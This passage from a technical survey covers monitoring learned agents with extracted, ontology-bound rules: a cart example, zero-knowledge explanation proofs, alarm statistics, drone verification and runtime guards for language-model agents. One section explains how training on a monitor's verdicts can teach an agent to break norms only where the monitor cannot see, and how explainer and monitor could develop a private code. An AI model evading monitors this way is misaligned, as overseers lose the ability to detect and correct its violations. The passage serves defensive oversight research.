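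An auditor could use its own Morgana to test a commercial system's soundness directly. The result is strongest if Arthur himself makes the decisions. If the cart keeps its original network and Arthur only predicts what it does, the guarantee shows only that Merlin's terms correlate with the cart's actions, not that the network relies on them. The theory also covers only two classes with a definite answer for each input, so it would have to be extended to handle a cart that can also turn or a stochastic policy.

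### Proofs that reveal nothing about the network

An operator may refuse all of these checks because they expose its network. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. In ExpProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, a bank first commits to its model's weights. It then gives each applicant a decision, an explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation from the committed model with the agreed method.

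The explanation comes from LIME, which here fits a simple formula to the model's outputs at sampled points around the applicant's data. The proof covers each step. The random numbers depend on a secret value from the bank and a value from the applicant, which stops the bank from choosing convenient points. Repeating the fitting inside the proof would take a lot of computation, so the proof instead shows that the formula is close enough to the best one.

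For neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. A variant that first searches for the nearest point with a different decision took almost 5 minutes. These networks had two hidden layers of 16 units, making them far smaller than a network that processes camera images.

A valid proof shows that the bank used one model throughout and followed the method correctly, but a correctly computed LIME explanation can still fit the model badly. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof offers no protection if the model itself is corrupt. That protection would require a further proof of how the developer trained the model, which they leave to other work.

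For extracted rules, proving fidelity would be more useful than proving that the explainer followed a particular algorithm. The monitor would pick the test states, and the operator would prove what the committed network does in each. Each LIME explanation in the experiments involved proving the model's output at 300 points, so for an equally small network, a test with 300 states should also take minutes at most. The monitor would then know the rules' error rate on those states without seeing the weights. It would still need separate assurance that the cart runs the committed network and that the cart's sensors deliver the kind of input used in the test.

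### Training an agent to satisfy its monitor

So far the monitor has only observed the cart. An operator might also use the monitor's verdicts in training, for instance by subtracting reward for each violation it reports. Training then favours any change that leads to fewer reports, whether the cart breaks the norm less often or breaks it only where the monitor doesn't detect it.

Suppose a cart breaks the norm 100 times a month and the monitor detects 95 of these violations, missing 5 because a rack blocks its view. Training removes 90 of the 95 visible violations and none of the hidden ones, so the cart now breaks the norm 10 times a month. The monitor detects 5 of those 10, so its detection rate has fallen from 95% to 50%, although the monitor itself hasn't changed. Anyone who still assumes a 95% rate will take 5 reports to mean about 5 violations. With more training, the reports could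 fall to zero while the hidden violations continue.

This doesn't require any intention to deceive. Blattner and colleagues relate their model to an older problem in economics, in which a worker with several tasks neglects those the employer doesn't measure. The effect is also likely to be stronger when training lasts longer and when the remaining violations bring more reward.

The rules can also become less accurate, as they did when Liu forced agents to obey their own extracted rules during training. If the operator trains the explainer and the monitor together and rewards them for agreeing, the two may develop a private code like Merlin's sea and sky. As with the leaky detector for Near, the rules would then score well but mislead any other agent that read them.

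The operator can make this less likely by keeping the grounding functions fixed during training and comparing the terms with independent measurements afterwards. A simulator is a better source of reward than the monitor's verdicts because its view is never blocked. The operator can also keep a second monitor, with different sensors, out of training altogether. If the first monitor reports far fewer violations after training and the second doesn't, the cart has probably adapted to the first.

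The second monitor stays independent only as long as its results don't influence the training. If the operator trains ten versions of the cart and keeps the one with the fewest reports from the second monitor, this also trains the cart against that monitor, though much more weakly. Using a monitor's results for training may still be worthwhile, since the cart in the example became ten times safer. But the operator then needs a new estimate of how much the monitor misses, from tests in which someone else knows the true number of violations.

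## Monitoring an agent with imperfect rules

Even an honest explainer's rules will be wrong about some of the agent's actions, so when an action disagrees with the rules, the monitor has to work out why before it responds.

### The monitoring cycle

Suppose the monitor is the program that controls traffic at the crossing, and it has the rule set *stop if Near, otherwise go*. For each moment it observes, it goes through four steps:

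1. *Ground the observation.* It determines whether Near holds, either from its own sensors or from readings the cart sends.
2. *Find the applicable rules.* If it can't tell whether Near holds, it makes no prediction.
3. *Compare.* It checks whether the cart did what the rule predicts.
4. *Respond.* It ignores a mismatch, logs it, queries the cart or its operator, or escalates by stopping the cart or calling a person.

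The third step must account for the delay between observation and action. If the cart takes half a second to brake, a controller that compares the person's position with the cart's speed at the same instant will flag even correct stops. It should compare the person's position with the cart's speed half a second later.

The best response depends on how likely a real fault is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose failing to react to a real fault does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Stopping the cart is then worthwhile if more than about 1% of such mismatches come from real faults. A query disrupts work less than a stop, so it makes sense at lower probabilities, provided the answer arrives in time. Logging takes almost no resources, and the monitor needs the log to notice gradual changes.

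### Why the rule and the cart disagree

A mismatch may mean the rule was wrong from the start, the policy has changed since the explainer extracted the rules, or the cart has done something forbidden. More than one of these can be true at once. The table uses the site norm that no vehicle may move while a person is within 2 metres.

| Situation | Rule predicts | Original policy | Cart's action now | What happened |
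|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 2 m | stop | go | go | Bad rule, forbidden action |
| Fast, 3 m | go | stop | stop | Bad rule |
| Slow, 3 m | go | go | stop | Changed policy |
| Fast, 1 m | stop | stop | go | Changed policy, forbidden action |

An operator can tell a bad rule from a changed policy by running the logged observation through the version of the network that the rules came from. If that network chooses the action the cart took, the rule was wrong. If it chooses the action the rule predicts, the policy has changed, or a sensor or brake has failed. An outside monitor has to rely on past error rates. A mismatch suggests a bad rule if the rule has always failed in that situation, or a change if it used to be right there.

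Some problems produce no mismatch. If retraining teaches the cart to stop when it is slow and a person is 2 metres away, its behaviour now matches the rule in that case, so mismatches become rarer even though the policy has changed. An action can also be both predicted and forbidden. Under the rule *stop within 1 metre, otherwise go*, a slow cart that passes someone 2 metres away does what the rule predicts but still breaks the norm, so the controller has to check the norm separately.

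### Norms in a shared vocabulary

Systems that check software agents against norms written in an ontology are much older than most work on explaining learned policies. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) describes one such system, KAoS, which used DAML, the predecessor of OWL. KAoS uses the word "policy" for a norm, not for the function by which an agent chooses its actions. A norm can be an authorization, which permits or forbids an action, or an obligation, which requires an action or waives the requirement. Each norm applies to a class of actions and its subclasses.

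KAoS also detects conflicts between norms. For example, one norm might forbid vehicles to move near a person while another requires them to clear a fire exit. KAoS ranks conflicting norms by their numerical priorities and how recent they are, then narrows the lower-ranked norm just enough to remove the conflict.

Programs called enforcers intercept an action before it happens and check whether the norms allow it. If part of the action's description is missing, KAoS treats a prohibition as applying and a permission as not applying, as a precaution. For the cart, an unknown distance would count as less than 2 metres, so the cart would have to stop. This assumption is sensible for enforcing a norm but dangerous for predicting what the cart will do. If the traffic controller assumed Near whenever the distance was unknown, it would predict that the cart stops, and might send another vehicle into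 its path.

If no norm covers an action, a default either allows or forbids it. Obligations are harder to enforce, because an enforcer can't prevent an agent from failing to act. It can only detect the failure afterwards, for instance when an agent hasn't sent a status report for five minutes. The 2003 version could represent obligations but enforced only authorizations.

*Automated Generation of Enforcement Mechanisms for Semantically-rich Security Policies* (Tonti, Montanari and colleagues, 2004) extended KAoS to enforce norms written in OWL on agents that run in Java. Separate services monitor conditions, decide which norms apply and carry out the decision. Java already checks permissions before a program opens a file or a network connection, so KAoS could intercept these actions without changes to the agents' code. A cart would need a similar checkpoint between its neural network and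 its motors. An outside monitor usually has no such checkpoint, so it can only observe the cart and ask someone else to stop it.

These systems evaluate each action as the agent attempts it and don't predict what the agent will do next. Extracted rules could add that prediction, which would allow earlier warnings.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the rules are wrong in 2.1% of steps, as the drone trees were on average, and the agent really departs from its usual behaviour in one step out of 10,000. Suppose also that the monitor catches every such deviation. In 10,000 steps, it raises about 210 false alarms and one true one, so only about 0.5% of its alarms are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

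pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of steps with a real deviation, d the share of deviations that the monitor catches, and f the share of normal steps that it flags by mistake. At 0.5%, stopping the cart at every mismatch wouldn't be worthwhile with the costs above. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to be about as low as p, which means a fidelity of 99.99%. Confirming such a figure would take about 30,000 independent checks without a single disagreement.

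The monitor can do better by tracking how reliable each rule is. Suppose the rules that cover 90% of steps are wrong only 0.1% of the time, and the rest are wrong 20.1% of the time. The average error rate is still 2.1%, but a mismatch with a reliable rule now reflects a real deviation about 9% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for an unreliable rule. If the monitor abstains where the unreliable rules apply, false alarms fall from 210 to 9 per 10,000 steps, but it misses a tenth of the deviations, assuming they are spread evenly. It can still check norms in those states, because checking a norm doesn't depend on the rules being right.

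Estimating the reliability of each rule takes a lot of data. The drone study had 20,000 held-out decisions for trees with about 1,800 leaves, an average of about 11 per leaf. A rule that is right in all 11 could still be wrong up to 24% of the time, at 95% confidence. An explainer can pool similar rules or collect extra decisions for the rules that matter most.

The monitor can also wait for several mismatches before raising an alarm. Suppose it divides the steps into windows of ten and raises an alarm only if a window contains at least three. If the rules' errors are independent, about 0.1% of normal windows trigger a false alarm, or about one per 10,000 steps. If a real deviation lasts ten steps and causes a mismatch in each, the monitor always catches it. With one such deviation per 10,000 steps, about half the alarms are real.

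The rules' errors tend to cluster. If they always came in runs of ten, 10,000 steps would contain about 21 runs, and each would look just like a real deviation.

| When the monitor raises an alarm | False alarms per 10,000 steps | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| At every mismatch | 210 | 0.5% |
| Only at mismatches with reliable rules | 9 | 9% |
| At three mismatches in ten steps, independent errors | 1 | 50% |
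| At three mismatches in ten steps, errors in runs of ten | 21 | 5% |

The last two rows assume that deviations last ten steps, and the last row counts alarms from the same run as one. Windows suit a gradual fault or a changed policy. For a single dangerous action, the monitor should rely on the norm instead, because one mismatch isn't enough to trigger a window's alarm and waiting for more takes time.

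### Checking the rules of a drone team

The drone trees were instead meant to estimate how often something bad happens. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal trained teams of three, five and seven simulated drones to capture three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone could send one of 128 messages to other drones within 8 cells.

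They then distilled each drone's policy into a tree. With only the 14 numbers a drone observes, fidelity was 78.2% for the five-drone team. The researchers designed 50 features to improve it. Spatial features such as distances raised fidelity to 89.4%, features about messages to 94.7%, and features about the task, such as the time remaining, to 97.9%.

A program translated the trees into input for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that calculates how likely an event is in a model with random transitions. Every test in a tree had to be computable from the model's whole-number variables, so, for example, "distance at most 3.5" became "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid.

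A joint model of the whole team would have been too large, so Farooq and Iqbal calculated the collision risk for each pair of drones and added up the results. If each pair's figure is right, the sum is at least as high as the risk that one or more pairs collide. The figures depended on a statistical model of how the other drones behave, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 separate runs.

The five-drone team met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. It failed the requirement to capture every target in time and one on dividing up roles. The researchers then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with PRISM's:

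| Event | Required probability | Calculated from the trees | Simulated with the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation kept throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured within 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
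| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures agree closely, perhaps partly because only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred within two cells of another drone. Most of them (68%) occurred where a drone had at least three others in communication range. A monitor could give less weight to mismatches in crowded areas, after checking how much time the drones spend there.

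The agreement supports claims about the networks empirically but does not prove them. PRISM's calculation covers the trees and the estimated neighbour model. To extend a result to the networks, we have to allow that any disagreement could lead to a collision. If tree and network disagree in a share ε of steps, the chance of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most Hε. The networks' collision probability is then at most 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. This bound is useless because no probability can exceed 1, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

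The support therefore comes from the simulations, which measure the networks' collision rate directly. The simulated drones start at random positions, so the risk could be different if drones start close together. The paper's argument about accumulated error is also weak, because the total error it allows is larger than the 1% limit on collision risk. It claims that the risk stays well below that limit, but it allows an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs in a seven-drone team, which adds up to 1.68 points.

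### Rules for language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents has mostly produced rules that block actions, not rules that describe a policy. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, conditions and a response, such as asking the user to confirm. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) points out that an action can satisfy every such rule and still be premature, for instance if a coding agent edits a file before establishing that it needs to.

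Rules can also come from recorded behaviour. *OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) mined an ontology from expert demonstrations and added to it from a language model and a public knowledge base. The system intercepts each action the agent proposes and checks whether the necessary earlier steps have happened and whether the action is physically possible. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, the agent scored 89.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 85.9 for the best earlier method.

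However, the rules sometimes block valid actions that no expert demonstrated. In a task on electrical conductivity, where several wirings work, the guarded agent succeeded in 78% of runs, compared with 88% for ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. A monitor with such rules would raise false alarms about harmless shortcuts.

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead mines rules from an agent's own failed and successful runs. A language model proposes rules of fixed types, such as that one action must come before another. A program then tests each rule on the logs to see which actions it would have blocked, and rejects rules that catch too few failures or block too many useful actions. An early version that learned only from failures wrongly blocked 61.4% of successful runs. A monitor could likewise test every rule on normal traces before using it to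 raise alarms.

Enforcing the mined rules cut the share of runs with violations from 70% to 0% in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Scores also rose, by 10.1 and 8.0 points respectively. The scores are better evidence that the rules helped, because the same guard both blocked violations and counted them. Giving the agent the same lessons as text barely changed how often it broke the rules.

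Zhao and colleagues also tested the other two guards. AgentSpec had a lower success rate than ReAct on three of four benchmarks, and OntoGuard had a lower rate than ReAct on two. These are a competitor's tests with a different language model, but they suggest that results for runtime rules depend heavily on the setup.

When it is unclear whether an action is allowed, some systems delay it instead of immediately permitting or blocking it. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an OWL ontology to classify each tool call as ready, waiting or forbidden. For example, an agent might try to send a payroll file to an address that is described as verified only in an email. The ontology requires verification from a trustworthy source, so the call waits while the agent looks up the address. If the address it finds differs from the one in the email, the system blocks the call. The waiting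 state is similar to the query step in the monitoring cycle.

None of the tested attacks on SecureGARD achieved its goal, but the ontology check was only part of the reason. One test included 477 attacked runs. The system altered incoming data before the agent used it in 421 of them, while the check rejected or delayed an action in only 13. In 26 runs, the agent carried out an action that served the attacker, but the attack still failed.

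*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these systems to a descriptive rule set. It describes each moment by a few true-or-false terms, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then estimates from recorded runs how often each combination of values leads to each of the others. The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the agent is to stay safe, and intervenes if the result is below a threshold.

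In simulated household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini had unsafe outcomes in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4%. When the monitor warned the agent and let it reconsider, unsafe outcomes fell to 14.1% and completion to 47.7%. When the monitor halted the agent at the same threshold, unsafe outcomes fell to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%.

A second test used Apollo, a driving system that isn't based on a language model. It illustrates the trade-off between early warnings and false alarms:

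| Intervene if the estimated chance of staying safe is below | False alarms on safe drives | Average warning time across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0.01 to 15.84 s |
| 50% | 75% | 0.01 to 23.02 s |
| 70% | 100% | 0.77 to 38.66 s |

The safe drives covered only six types of scenario. A warning of 0.01 seconds has no practical use, though the paper counts it as a successful detection. The models came from 30 runs per task or scenario, but the statistical guarantee for household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000.

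### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

A limited search found no study that goes all the way from ontology-bound rules of a learned sequential policy to an independent agent that monitors with them. Several studies cover part of the chain:

| Study | Source of the rules or model | Vocabulary | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farooq and Iqbal | Each drone's learned policy | 50 designed features | Calculating risks before deployment |
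| OntoGuard | Expert demonstrations and general knowledge | An ontology | Blocking actions |
| MetaAct | The agent's failed and successful runs | A fixed menu of rule types | Blocking actions |
| ProbGuard | The agent's recorded runs | Terms chosen for each safety requirement | Warning or halting the agent |

*OntoAct* (2026) also uses an ontology built from past experience to check what a language model proposes, but the check is part of the agent's own reasoning. In all of these systems, the developers control both the agent and the check. None of the papers tests a monitor from another manufacturer that has its own sensors and knows the agent only through published rules. In such a test, researchers would have to introduce deviations deliberately so that they know which alarms are real.

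### When to extract the rules again

After any update to the network, the operator should treat the old rules as unconfirmed. The quickest check is to run the new network on stored states, including rare ones where a norm applies, and compare its actions with those the old rules predict. If the rules fail about as often as before and in the same states, they can stay in use. Otherwise, the explainer needs to extract them again, even if the new network agrees with them more often. Repeating a full safety calculation can also be practical. For the drones, it took 52 minutes with five and under four hours with seven.

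An outside monitor may not know that the agent has been updated. If the mismatch rate doubles from 2.1% to 4.2%, the monitor needs about 550 independent steps for a 90% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But the update might affect only fast carts within 1 metre of a person, a situation that occurs in one state in 1,000. Even if the cart now does the wrong thing every time, the overall rate rises only to about 2.2%, which would take about 180,000 steps to notice. A monitor that tracks each rule separately could notice much sooner. If the rule for this situation has held in all 300 tests, a single failure is a good reason to query the operator.

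Rules that rarely apply are hard to evaluate in use. MetaAct can retire a rule that proves unhelpful after four uses, but only 2 of its 23 ScienceWorld rules were used that often, so this safeguard did not affect the results. The operator has to create test cases for rare situations.

Language-model agents need the same checks whenever their model, instructions or tools change. ProbGuard doesn't update its model of the agent while monitoring, so after such a change it would calculate risks from the agent's old behaviour.

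SecureGARD lets a language model propose changes to its rules. Each change must be logically consistent, have support from several independent tasks, preserve a list of protected conclusions and pass a test on held-out cases. The system picks the smallest acceptable change, gives the revised rules a version number and freezes them before deployment. An explainer could revise its rules the same way and publish the network's version with them, so that a monitor can tell whether the rules were extracted from the version it is monitoring.

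For descriptive rules, the protected list should contain definitions and norms but no predictions. If an updated cart no longer stops for a person 1 metre away, the new rules have to predict this so that the monitor can detect the conflict with the norm before the cart reaches the crossing.
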